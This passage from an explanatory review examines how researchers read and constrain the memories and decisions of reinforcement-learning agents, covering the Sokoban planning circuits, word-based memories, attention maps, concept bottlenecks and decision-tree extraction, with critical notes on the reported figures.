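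The real network has a similar weakness. It trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on much larger ones its paths fade before they connect. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that stronger weights should help. In the toy corridor, multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises it to 0.96, and the strength ten squares away rises to 0.66. When they multiplied the real network's recurrent weights by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares instead of 15 by 15. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of a level that it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. In the toy corridor, a factor of 1.4 makes the signal grow with distance. According to the paper's appendix, that factor made the real network's activity chaotic on the 40-by-40 level, but the main text gives 1.4 as the factor that helped.

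This is a successful prediction about situations the agent had never met, which is rare in work on agent memory. However, the agent's final layers accept only boards of the original size, so the researchers replaced them with a small classifier, which had chosen the same move as the original layers 77.9% of the time.

The agent must also stop paths and replace them with better ones. Walls and targets contribute negative values that prevent a path from running through them. The weights that extend a path can also carry negative values back along it, gradually erasing a route that leads to a dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by forcing the negative values to be positive when a path was about to collapse. The neighbouring part of the path then survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. In one Sokoban level, the altered network planned a route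 through a wall.

If two paths leave the same square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger path remains. Removing the weights between two of these channels left both paths active. Once one box path remains, the agent's movement channels copy it, shifted to the square behind the box where the agent must stand. The next-action channels then pick out the next move.

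These mechanisms are stronger evidence than the pictures that the agent evaluates its plans. In the 2024 study, the researchers concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't compare plans, because they never found two plans in memory at once or a value attached to a plan. The 2025 study shows two routes active at once and competing with each other.

However, the network doesn't always choose the route that earns the most reward. In one level, the researchers started the memory with two unfinished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The longer route won, although every step costs the agent reward. When they left three squares of the longer route unfinished, the shorter one won. The network normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner, not because it measures length. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the strength of a path as a learned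 value, and on that basis call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal optimisation. Whether that name fits depends on whether a signal that ignores length counts as an evaluation of the path.

### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues call this account a partial reverse-engineering, and they give no single figure for how much of the agent's behaviour it reproduces. Their evidence supports the components individually, but it does not show that a simplified network built from them could play Sokoban.

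The researchers predicted each channel's activity from 17 labelled features, such as the positions of targets and the future moves of boxes. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 66.4% for box-movement channels, or about 44% of the variance, and 50.8% for agent-movement channels. The researchers regard these values as lower bounds, because yes-or-no features can't capture paths that are still growing or that the network later rejects.

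The account also omits the cell state carried over from the previous step. This makes the explanation simpler, but the agent uses that state, since performance fell by 21% when the researchers replaced it with its average value. They can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes the plan for no useful reason. The 21 unlabeled channels may be involved.

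The main structures seem stable across training runs. In four more networks trained from different random starts, an automatic search found 28 to 36 planning channels and similar weights for extending paths. Most also had the pattern of mutual suppression. On the hand-labelled network, the search matched the labels for box and agent channels with an F1 score of only 73.7%, so the counts are approximate. The comparison across networks covered channels and average weights but did not repeat the ablations and edits.

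### The help of a grid

Much of this success depends on the layout of the memory. A probe with only 160 weights can find a plan because the memory reserves a place for each square and the same weights apply to every square. A researcher can open one channel and see a route on the board. The Doom agent's 128 numbers have no such arrangement, so someone reading them by eye has to guess which ones belong together. Guez and colleagues chose the grid because it suits images, not to make the memory readable, but it works much like a layout designed for reading. In the 2024 comparison, the agent with this memory solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels, against 59.4% for a larger network without recurrent memory.

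That larger network, a ResNet, computes everything afresh from each image, yet a probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 84.5% on its activations. Plans therefore don't require a recurrent memory, but the ResNet, like the DRC agent, is convolutional and processes the board as a grid. A smaller DRC agent with one layer and one tick also formed plans, mostly for the near future, and a probe for its box directions scored 72.3%. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in DRC agents of other sizes, in a ResNet and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer or an ordinary LSTM might learn a different algorithm.

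The closest evidence from a memory without a grid concerns maps instead of plans. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a point at a given distance and direction in an unfamiliar building. The agents sensed only their own movement, and their fully connected and recurrent networks had no built-in bias towards mapping. The agents reached the goal about 95% of the time and used information from about 1,000 steps back. The researchers found maps of the surroundings in the agents' memories, but these were selective and depended on the task. A memory that isn't laid out as a space can therefore hold spatial information, though no single element of it shows the map.

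Sokoban has other advantages for this work besides its grid. Bush and colleagues could label every square because the program records every push, and they could name the right concepts in advance because the game involves little besides moving boxes. Checking a decoded map likewise requires the true floor plan, which a simulator provides. A household robot would have no squares to label, and someone would first have to decide what counts as a step of its plan. Reading the activations of language models poses the same difficulty, because their plans might concern almost anything.

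## Agents built with a memory that people can read

The Sokoban agent's memory was easier to study because it happened to share the layout of the board. A designer can also choose the form of an agent's memories in advance. In *Semantic HELM*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2023) built an agent whose record of the past is a list of English words. Its scores suggest that such a record need not reduce performance much, but only two of the environments they used really test memory. The words can also be wrong without harming the agent's performance.

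### From images to words to a vector

Semantic HELM relies on two networks that other researchers had already trained. Both stay frozen, which means that learning the task doesn't change their weights. CLIP, trained on images and their captions, turns an image or a piece of text into a vector, and an image and a fitting caption get similar vectors. TransformerXL is a language model. The agent works as follows:

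1. Before training, the researchers list the tokens (words or parts of words) that both models know, and compute a CLIP vector $e_v$ for each token $v$.
2. At each step, CLIP turns the current image $o_t$ into a vector, and the program retrieves the $k$ tokens whose vectors point in the most similar direction.
3. The language model receives these tokens as text and combines them with its record $c_{t-1}$ of earlier tokens into a vector $h_t$.
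4. A separate convolutional network, trained on the task, processes the current image.
5. The policy chooses an action from $h_t$ and the output of the convolutional network.

With one token per image, the memory computes

$$v_t = \arg\max_v \, \cos\big(e_v,\ \text{CLIP}(o_t)\big), \qquad h_t = \text{LM}(c_{t-1}, v_t).$$

People can read the tokens from step 2 as a log of the game, but not the output of the convolutional network or $h_t$, which is as opaque as the hidden state of any recurrent network.

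Unlike a probe, the log can still show that the agent doesn't remember something. The convolutional network receives only the current image, so earlier images can affect the action only through the words. If nothing in the log distinguishes a key from a ball, the agent can't remember which one it saw, unless it left a trace in the world, for example by where it stood. But a word in the log may not affect the action, because the language model may lose the information when it computes $h_t$, or the policy may ignore it.

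### Scores by environment

Paischer and colleagues compared Semantic HELM with several other agents. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 learn a recurrent model of their environment. HELMv2, an earlier design from the same group, also feeds CLIP's output to a frozen language model, but as a rescaled vector instead of words. Another agent had no memory.

| Environment | Semantic HELM compared with other agents | Can an agent without memory do well? |
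|---|---|---|
| Six MiniGrid tasks (2D grids) | Final score about equal to DreamerV3 and HELMv2, but DreamerV3 learned much faster | Yes |
| MiniGrid Memory | Equal to DreamerV3, with faster and more stable learning | No |
| Eight MiniWorld tasks (simple 3D rooms) | Equal to HELMv2, below DreamerV2 | Yes |
| Avalon (3D survival game) | 0.155, against 0.168 for DreamerV2 and 0.145 for HELMv2 | Yes: 0.146 |
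| Psychlab continuous recognition | Well above HELMv2 and both Dreamer agents | No |

In MiniGrid Memory, the agent sees an object in the first room and must choose the matching one at the end of a corridor. In the Psychlab task, objects appear one after another on a screen, and the agent must indicate whether it has seen each one before. An episode lasts about 2,000 steps and usually requires remembering up to 50 objects. An agent that always gives the same answer scores around 30. Neither Dreamer agent beat that score, and HELMv2 beat it by much less than Semantic HELM did.

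Paischer and colleagues also state that Semantic HELM needs about 100 times fewer steps on this task than earlier methods. It trained for 10 million steps, while the earlier methods took billions to converge. But the papers on those methods report scores relative to human performance without the figures needed to convert them, so Paischer and colleagues couldn't compare the final scores, and the methods may not have performed equally well.

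CLIP's earlier training is probably part of the advantage, since an agent that already recognises objects has less to learn than a Dreamer agent that starts from nothing. HELMv2 had the same kind of head start and still did worse, so turning images into words probably helped too. When two views of an object produce the same word, the agent can check whether it has seen the object before by looking for that word in the log.

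HELMv2 is the closest thing to a matched baseline for measuring how readable words affect performance. Semantic HELM, which stores readable words, scored about the same as HELMv2 on MiniGrid and MiniWorld, 0.010 higher on Avalon and clearly higher on Psychlab. The match is imperfect because HELMv2 needs an image encoder whose output has the same length as the language model's word vectors, while Semantic HELM can use any encoder. The choice of encoder matters, since replacing Semantic HELM's with another version of CLIP substantially lowered its score on MiniGrid Memory.

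Running the language model at every step also takes time. Paischer and colleagues list this as a limitation but say their agent is still more efficient than DreamerV2 because its memory needs no training. A run took about two hours on MiniGrid and two days on Psychlab.

### Why easy tasks reveal little about the cost

On Avalon, the difference between Semantic HELM and the agent without memory was 0.009, which was not statistically significant. Paischer and colleagues then trained the agent without memory for 50 million steps instead of 10 million. It scored 0.200, about the same as the 0.199 and 0.203 that the benchmark's makers had reported for two agents with memory.

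Avalon therefore doesn't seem to be memory-improvable in Tao and colleagues' sense. Even a log of random words might not lower an agent's score there, because the policy could learn to ignore it. Equal scores show that the readable memory doesn't hurt performance, but not that it stores what a task requires.

A task can also be too hard to show whether a readable memory lowers performance. On the Avalon tasks "navigate" and "find", where a record of the past could plausibly help, none of the five agents scored above 0.006 after 10 million steps. They were failing for other reasons, so even a perfect memory would have made no visible difference.

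Adding a memory can change an agent's score for reasons unrelated to remembering. In two simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents given only positions outscored memoryless agents given the full state. Wang and colleagues call such an effect memory bias, and measure it as the difference in score between an agent with memory and one without on a fully visible task. They use the term "observability gap" for the loss from having to infer the state.

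These two quantities could help explain a measured loss in performance. Suppose an agent without memory scores 90 on the fully visible version of a game. An agent with an opaque memory scores 95 on that version and 80 on the partly hidden one, while an agent with a readable memory scores 85 and 78. The readable design scores 2 points lower than the opaque one on the hidden version, but it loses only 7 points when part of the game is hidden, against 15 for the opaque design. It also scores below the agent without memory when everything is visible. The readable memory would then be making up for the hidden information better, and the lower score would come from some other effect of the design, such as slower learning.

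### The ablation on readability and performance

Paischer and colleagues examined the trade-off between interpretability and performance by changing one part of the agent at a time and training each version on MiniGrid Memory with 30 random starts. They report the results as learning curves and verbal descriptions, without a table of scores, so only the direction and rough size of each effect are clear.

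| Change | What people can read afterwards | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP also processes the current image for the policy | Past and present images, as words | Worse |
| The convolutional network supplies the memory's input | Nothing | Drastically worse |
| An arbitrary mapping assigns words to images | Words unrelated to the images | Drastically worse |
| An LSTM replaces the language model | Past images, as words | No better than guessing |

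Only the first change made more of the agent readable, and it lowered performance. This is direct evidence of a trade-off between the two. Paischer and colleagues conclude that the agent has to learn task-specific features from the current image, which explains why they left half of its input unreadable. The second change removed the readable words and also lowered performance, because the convolutional network has to learn useful features before it can pass them to the memory.

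The version with an LSTM chose between the two objects at random, even though the words in its log came from the same procedure as those of the successful agent. Someone who compared the two logs therefore couldn't tell which agent was using its memory. Paischer and colleagues expect that the LSTM would learn the task with more training, since an ordinary LSTM agent solved it after about 5 million steps and they allowed only 2 million here.

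They take the third change as evidence that the meaning of the words matters. But the words the successful agent stored on this task didn't have the right meaning either.

### A ball called "miner"

In MiniGrid Memory, the object in the first room is a ball or a key, drawn as a simple coloured shape. CLIP, which learned from images on the web, consistently matched the ball to "miner" and the key to "narrow". Any two different words would work for the agent, as long as each object always gets the same one. But these words could mislead a person reading the log, who could reasonably conclude that the agent had met a miner in a narrow passage.

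The memory is therefore readable, but incorrectly labelled. To interpret it, someone has to watch several games and write down which object each word stands for. This is much the same work as finding out what an element of the Doom agent's hidden state represents, although the code is simpler and the reader knows that nothing else is stored.

If "miner" and "narrow" work, the task can't require words with correct meanings. The arbitrary mapping may instead have failed because it gave the ball and the key the same word, or gave one object different words in different views. Counting how often each object got each word would show whether either happened.

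On more realistic images, the words are often right, as they were for most objects in the Psychlab task and many things in Avalon. But when a bee flew close to the agent in Avalon, the bee's feelers produced the word "sword", and the dead bee later produced "crab". These errors are harder to catch than "miner", because a survival game could plausibly contain swords and crabs.

Other errors harm the agent and are easy to see. In the Psychlab task, the memory recorded two different objects as "icon" and another two as "tuber". An agent with such a log is likely to mistake the second object for a repeat of the first. Paischer and colleagues traced this to the low resolution of the images, and at a higher resolution the objects got different words. Because the memory was readable, the researchers could find the cause of the error without knowing how the agent used the words.

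Getting better words required human effort. For Avalon, CLIP at first tended to retrieve words such as "screenshot" and "biome", which describe every image equally well. To counter this, the researchers placed each candidate word in phrases chosen by hand for that environment, such as "a screenshot of a". They also tried BLIP-2, a network that writes whole captions. It recognised colours and objects but often combined them wrongly, for example describing a frog beside a rock as sitting on top of the rock. Captions also vary in length, so the memory takes more computation to process.

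Editing the log would test whether the agent uses a word as a reader assumes. If it does, replacing "miner" with "narrow" throughout the log should make the agent walk to the key at the end of the corridor. The paper reports no such edit, although the experiment would be far easier than in Sokoban, where the researchers first had to find a direction in the hidden state.

### Keys that turn into pictures

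Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, built an Atari agent that compares each situation with a small set of stored examples. It is a deep Q-network, which estimates for every action the total future reward, or Q-value, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Their version has 20 keys for each action. A key is a learned vector of 256 numbers with a fixed value between −25 and 25. The network turns the current images into a vector $h(s)$ and computes

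$$w_i = \frac{\exp(h(s)\cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(h(s)\cdot k_j)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $k_i$ are the keys for action $a$ and $v_i$ are their values. For example, if "right" gave a weight of 0.8 to a key worth 25 and 0.2 to one worth −5, its Q-value would be 19. Training also requires that another network can reconstruct the images from $h(s)$. The same network can then turn a key into a picture of a situation in which, say, moving right should earn 25 points.

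The keys in Annasamy and Sycara's key-value memory don't change during a game, and the agent carries nothing from one step to the next. It therefore can't use this memory to recall what it no longer observes, as an agent must under partial observability. The keys are more like a summary of what the agent learned in training.

After 10 million frames, the agent outscored an ordinary double deep Q-network in all eight games. In Venture it scored about 14 times as much (985 against 71), and in Ms. Pac-Man nearly three times as much (6,132 against 2,251). These figures don't isolate the effect of the keys, because the new agent also explored by trying actions whose value was uncertain, while the baseline explored at random. The new agent also trained with extra objectives, which made training take about twice as long.

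Tests within the same design give a better estimate of the loss in performance. When Annasamy and Sycara gave the reconstruction objective 10 or 100 times more weight, the pictures became clearer, but the Ms. Pac-Man score fell to 3,245 and 3,013 respectively, which they describe as a drop of about 45%. Each score is an average of three runs. Architecture and exploration stayed the same, so this is one of the few cases in which researchers changed almost nothing but readability and saw a clear drop in performance. The tests don't measure the effect of the original, weaker reconstruction objective on the score.

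The pictures for Ms. Pac-Man showed yellow blobs in different places for different actions. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the agent had memorised positions of the player's figure together with the right move for each. To measure how well the pictures account for the agent's behaviour, they chose actions by comparing the current image with the pictures instead of comparing $h(s)$ with the keys. These choices matched the agent's real action in at most 31% of cases. Choosing at random among nine actions would match about 11%, but always guessing the most common action would match more than a fifth, because three actions made up nearly 65% of the agent's moves.

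The pictures thus explained individual decisions poorly, but they led to useful experiments. Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet right next to a path the agent had taken in training, and the agent followed its old path without eating the pellet. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had learned to do, and failed to clear the ships. These are single examples made by hand, but they agree with the later work on finite-state machines, which also suggested that Atari agents memorise successful sequences.

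### Seeing where an agent looks

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, left the contents of the memory opaque and made it visible what information the memory requests. Their Atari agent first turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions. An LSTM, which chooses the actions, then produces four queries from its previous hidden state. Each query $q$ yields an attention weight for every position and a weighted sum:

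$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q\cdot K_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(q\cdot K_{i'j'})}, \qquad a = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}V_{ij}.$$

Here $K_{ij}$ and $V_{ij}$ are the numbers that the network computed for position $(i,j)$, including a code for the position. The LSTM receives only the four sums as information about the screen at that step, which is a severe bottleneck. The weights form a map that people can lay over the game.

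Mott and colleagues trained the agent on 57 games. Its median score was 407% of human performance, compared with 285% for a network without memory and 45% for an LSTM agent without attention. They call the design competitive with the state of the art, which is fair for the average. Game by game, though, it beat the memoryless network in 26 games, lost in 26 and tied in five. Some of the differences were extreme:

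| Game | No memory | LSTM without attention | Attention agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 50.9% | 2.7% | 1,138.9% |
| Seaquest | 8.5% | 0.6% | 546.5% |
| Pong | 118.1% | 2.0% | 118.1% |
| Battle Zone | 151.9% | 216.2% | 2.1% |
| Chopper Command | 5,885.2% | 8,622.1% | 12.3% |
| Tennis | 307.4% | 153.5% | 0.7% |

The LSTM baseline probably failed to train properly in many games. Its score of 2% in Pong, for example, means it hardly learned to play. Comparing the attention agent with this baseline should isolate the effect of attention in an agent with memory, but the baseline's failures make the attention agent look better than it would against a well-trained one. The attention agent's near-zero scores in Battle Zone and Tennis may also be training failures, or the bottleneck may remove something those games require. The baselines also used a deeper network to process the image, so the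 agents differ in more than attention.

In another test, Mott and colleagues kept the bottleneck but no longer used the LSTM to generate the queries. One version used the same learned queries at every step, and its median over seven games was 275%, compared with 541% for the full agent. The memory's control over attention therefore seems to improve play, although not in every game. In Seaquest, the version with fixed queries scored 1,436% and the full agent only 28%. The full agent had reached 547% in the main experiment, which suggests that differences in training can matter as much as the design.

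Unlike many studies of attention, this one tested whether the agent uses the regions that its attention maps highlight. The researchers set all weights below a tenth of the largest one to zero and had the agent keep playing. Its scores were 88% of the original in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points. The agent evidently didn't depend heavily on the regions with small weights, though a loss of 10 or 20% is possible in some games.

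They also pasted the image of an enemy fish into Seaquest at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. The fish wasn't part of the game, so it stayed where it was, and the agent turned back and fired again. This intervention on the input had a sensible result, but it is a single example.

The maps also suggested strategies the agent was using. In Space Invaders, it kept attention on a spot on either side of its ship, which Mott and colleagues call a trip-wire, and moved away when a bullet crossed one. In Ms. Pac-Man, it attended to the corridors ahead of the player, which they interpret as scanning possible routes. They based these interpretations mainly on watching the maps. Pasting a bullet onto a trip-wire, and another just outside it, would test the trip-wire interpretation with the method they used for the fish.

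Even a correct map leaves much of the agent unexplained. The network that builds the grid is recurrent, so a position in the grid can contain information from earlier frames and neighbouring positions. The objection to attention weights over recurrent states therefore applies here too. The map also shows where the agent looked, but not what it stored afterwards.

### Facts, photographs and maps

Some newer designs avoid the problem of wrong labels by getting the labels from the environment. In *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability*, Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2026) describe an agent that walks through 49 rooms and at every step must answer a question about where a person or object is. It observes each room as a list of facts, such as "Sarah is in the kitchen", and stores up to 512 of them. The agent also records when it added and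 last used each fact, and how often it has recalled it.

A neural network then chooses among named rules for answering, exploring and forgetting. In an example from the paper, the memory contains these facts at step 12:

| Fact | Added | Last used | Times recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah is in the living room | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Sarah is in the kitchen | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| The floor lamp is in the attic | 2 | 9 | 3 |

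If someone asks where Sarah is, the rule "most recently added" gives the kitchen, while "most recently used" and "most frequently used" give the living room. If the memory could hold only three facts and had to make room for a new one, forgetting the least-used fact would delete Sarah's move to the kitchen, and forgetting the oldest would delete the fact about the lamp. A reader can trace any answer to a fact and a rule, but the reason the network selected that rule is hidden in its weights.

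The best version of the readable agent scored 47.28 correct answers out of 100, against 9.40 for an LSTM agent and 11.40 for a transformer. This gap is weak evidence of what readability costs in performance, because the agents had different tasks to learn. The neural agents had to choose directly among 245 combinations of answer and movement, with only 20,000 steps to learn from. The readable agent started with working procedures for looking up facts and planning routes, and had to learn only when to use each one.

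The fixed-rule agents in the same study are a closer match for the learned agent because they share its memory and procedures. One of them, which judging by its name picks rules at random, scored 46.28. With five runs each, the 95% interval for the learned agent's advantage over it is about −0.9 to +2.9, so nearly all of the performance comes from the memory and the hand-written rules. Kim and colleagues conclude that adaptivity and inspectability need not conflict in this setting. That may be true, but both agents in this comparison were readable, so it doesn't show whether readability lowers performance.

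Most environments don't supply facts in words. In *MemER*, Sridhar, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave a robot a memory of photographs, which people can understand without labels. A vision-language model receives the most recent camera frames and up to eight older ones that it selected earlier. The model writes a short instruction, such as "look in right bin", and a second network carries it out. To avoid storing near-duplicates, the program groups frames that the model nominated within a short interval and keeps the middle one. For example, if the maximum distance is 5 and the model nominates frames 1, 3, 3, 4 and 10, the program keeps frames 3 and 10.

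The second network receives only current observations, so the past can influence the robot's movements only through the written instruction. People can check both the photographs and the instruction, but not how the model used the photographs to produce the instruction. A photograph of an open bin shows many objects, and the model may have kept it for any of them.

Sridhar and colleagues report that the system outperformed earlier methods on three real tasks that required minutes of memory, including a search for objects in three bins. For each kind of subtask, a human annotator had to decide whether the robot should remember the first frame, the last frame or none. Operators also recorded 50 demonstrations per task.

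*AtlasVA* (2026) argues more generally against relying on words, because text loses the geometry that spatial tasks depend on. Its memory combines maps of dangerous and useful places with example images and written skills, and outperformed text-based memories in Sokoban, robot manipulation and other tasks. But the system also turns its maps into extra rewards during training, so its advantage may come partly from better training. A fair comparison would give the text-based agents the same rewards.

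## Agents that must decide through named concepts or decision trees

The agents with readable memories still chose their actions through unreadable networks, but a designer can constrain the decision too. In a concept bottleneck model, one network predicts quantities that people have named, such as "bone spur" or "distance to the ball", and the decision may use only those quantities. If a decision tree then chooses the action, a person can trace how the concepts led to it. Several agents of this kind have matched the scores of unconstrained ones, but often with help that the unconstrained agents didn't get.

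### Accuracy with named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two stages:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c),$$

where $x$ is the input, $\hat c$ the list of predicted concepts and $\hat y$ the output. If a doctor thinks the model has wrongly detected a bone spur, she can correct that entry and rerun $f$.

Early versions lost to ordinary networks in accuracy, which gave rise to the belief that readable concepts are costly. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested that belief with modern networks. They graded knee arthritis from X-rays using 10 clinical concepts, and identified 200 bird species from photographs using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two stages in three ways. The independent model learns $f$ from the true concepts, the sequential model learns $f$ from the predictions of a finished $g$, and the joint model learns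 both at once by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on predicting the concepts correctly. Lower numbers are better in both columns, and the X-ray grades run from 0 to 3.

| Model | Typical error, X-ray grade | Wrong species, birds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network, also trained to predict concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |
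| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

Every bottleneck did worse than the standard network on the birds, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, so Koh and colleagues' description of the accuracies as comparable is fair only for the X-rays. The network in the second row is a better baseline than the standard network because it also received the concept labels, though its decision did not have to depend on them. Against that network, the joint model's advantage on X-rays shrinks from 0.023 to 0.007, which is within the spread between training runs, and its loss on birds grows to 3.7 points.

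The X-ray task also suits a bottleneck unusually well because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade, so the list of concepts was nearly complete by definition. Few agent tasks come with such a complete list.

### Three sources of loss

A bottleneck can lower the score because the list lacks something the task requires, because $g$ predicts the concepts wrongly, or because $f$ is too simple to use them well. Researchers can separate these losses by training intermediate versions. Let $S(c, \text{net})$ be the score of a neural network that receives the true concepts, and $S(\hat c, \text{tree})$ that of a decision tree that receives predicted ones. Then

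$$C = \underbrace{S_{\text{baseline}} - S(c, \text{net})}_{\text{missing concepts}} + \underbrace{S(c, \text{net}) - S(\hat c, \text{net})}_{\text{prediction errors}} + \underbrace{S(\hat c, \text{net}) - S(\hat c, \text{tree})}_{\text{simple rule}}.$$

Suppose an unconstrained agent scores 100, a network with true concepts 92, a network with predicted concepts 85, and a tree with predicted concepts 80. Of the 20 points lost, 8 come from missing concepts, 7 from prediction errors and 5 from the tree. A better object detector could recover at most 7 points. The split depends somewhat on the order in which the changes are made, since wrong concepts may lower a tree's score more than a network's. The loss from missing concepts can even be negative, because an agent that receives true concepts doesn't have to learn to extract them from raw input.

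In the X-ray task, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, so wrongly predicted concepts caused a good part of the error. They probably explain most of the lost accuracy on birds too. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, so a model that predicted every attribute correctly could identify any species with a unique list. But the independent model got 3.4% of attributes wrong, or about four of the 112 in an average photograph.

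### An Atari agent that uses objects and relations

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, which choose an action in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as type, size, colour, and present and previous position.
2. Fixed functions compute relations from these properties, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
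3. A rule chooses the action from the properties and relations. The researchers first train a small neural network to do this, then copy it into a decision tree.

The relations matter because each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one number with a threshold. Suppose a ball and a paddle can each be at 16 heights, and the tree must decide whether the ball is lower. It needs one test if it is given the distance between them, but at least 30 if it is given only the two heights. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees got worse in six of nine games, while the neural version got noticeably worse in only one. The remaining concepts still contained the same information, so the trees' loss came from the simplicity of their rules.

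Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with a convolutional network trained on images. In the guided versions, people removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards. Each score is an average of three training runs. The scores are presumably for the decision-tree version, since the researchers use "SCoBots" without a qualifier to refer to it.

| Game | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Image network | Image network, older game setup |
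|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 51.4 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

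Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as the image network in every game. The unguided agents' scores roughly support this, but the guided agent scored 21 points less than the image network in Boxing. The image network may also have been a weak baseline. It scored almost five times as much in Asterix and 17 times as much in Kangaroo under the older setup, which limited the size of rewards during training and never randomly forced the agent to repeat an action. The table has no SCoBots scores for that setup.

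The inputs differ even more, because the SCoBots object extractor reads positions from the game's internal memory, while the image network must learn to find the objects. SCoBots therefore get almost perfect concepts, which nearly eliminates prediction errors as a source of lost performance. To simulate a worse extractor, the researchers hid 5% of the objects and added random errors to the positions, typically of about three pixels. Only Kangaroo scores fell noticeably, but the test used the neural version, and a tree with sharp thresholds might be more sensitive.

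Missing concepts remain a problem. Delfosse and colleagues say their object lists can't fully describe Ms. Pac-Man, because the player must navigate a maze and the lists leave out its walls.

### The shortcut in Pong

The tree for Pong revealed a fault that the agent's score did not show. The agent chose its moves by comparing the height of its own paddle with that of its opponent, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation of 99.6%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agent did no better than one that moves at random.

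The image network's performance collapsed in the same test, although its saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would watch. Hiding the opponent also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could by itself confuse an image network. The researchers therefore built another version of the game in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, and they cite both tests as evidence against the maps.

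To correct the fault, the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It then played well with or without a visible opponent, and it scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before. The repair took one edit because the shortcut relied on a named object. The tree had only suggested the cause of the fault, and the researchers had to change the game to confirm it.

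Other repairs relied on extra rewards, so the higher scores don't measure the effect of readability alone. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent for being close to the flags it should pass between, but it learned to stop between them, so they added a reward for speed. In Kangaroo, the agent learned to rescue the young kangaroo, instead of staying at the bottom to punch monkeys, when it was rewarded for approaching it.

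Changing a concept inside an agent can also show whether the agent uses it. Grupen (2023) did this with teams of agents in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. In a capture-the-flag game, one agent played worse only when Grupen altered its concepts of the opposing attacker and its own flag, which suggested that it had taken the role of defender.

### Copying a network into a tree

SCoBots obtain their tree with VIPER, a method introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a trained network. It lets the tree play, records the action the network would have taken in each situation, adds these examples to the data, and trains a new tree. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree. The tree needs examples from its own play because, after its first mistake, it could reach situations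 that never came up in the network's games.

It also gives more weight to situations in which a mistake is expensive:

$$\text{weight}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the future reward the network can expect in situation $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is what remains if the agent first takes action $a$. If two actions are worth 10 and 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If they are worth 10 and −10, it is 20, and the second situation is 200 times as likely to enter the training sample. In Pong, this reduced the size of a perfect tree from 7,967 nodes to 769.

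| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah (simulated running) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The trees matched the networks in three tasks, but both reached the maximum score in all three. In half-cheetah, where no maximum limited the scores, the tree, despite its size, scored about 4% lower than the network.

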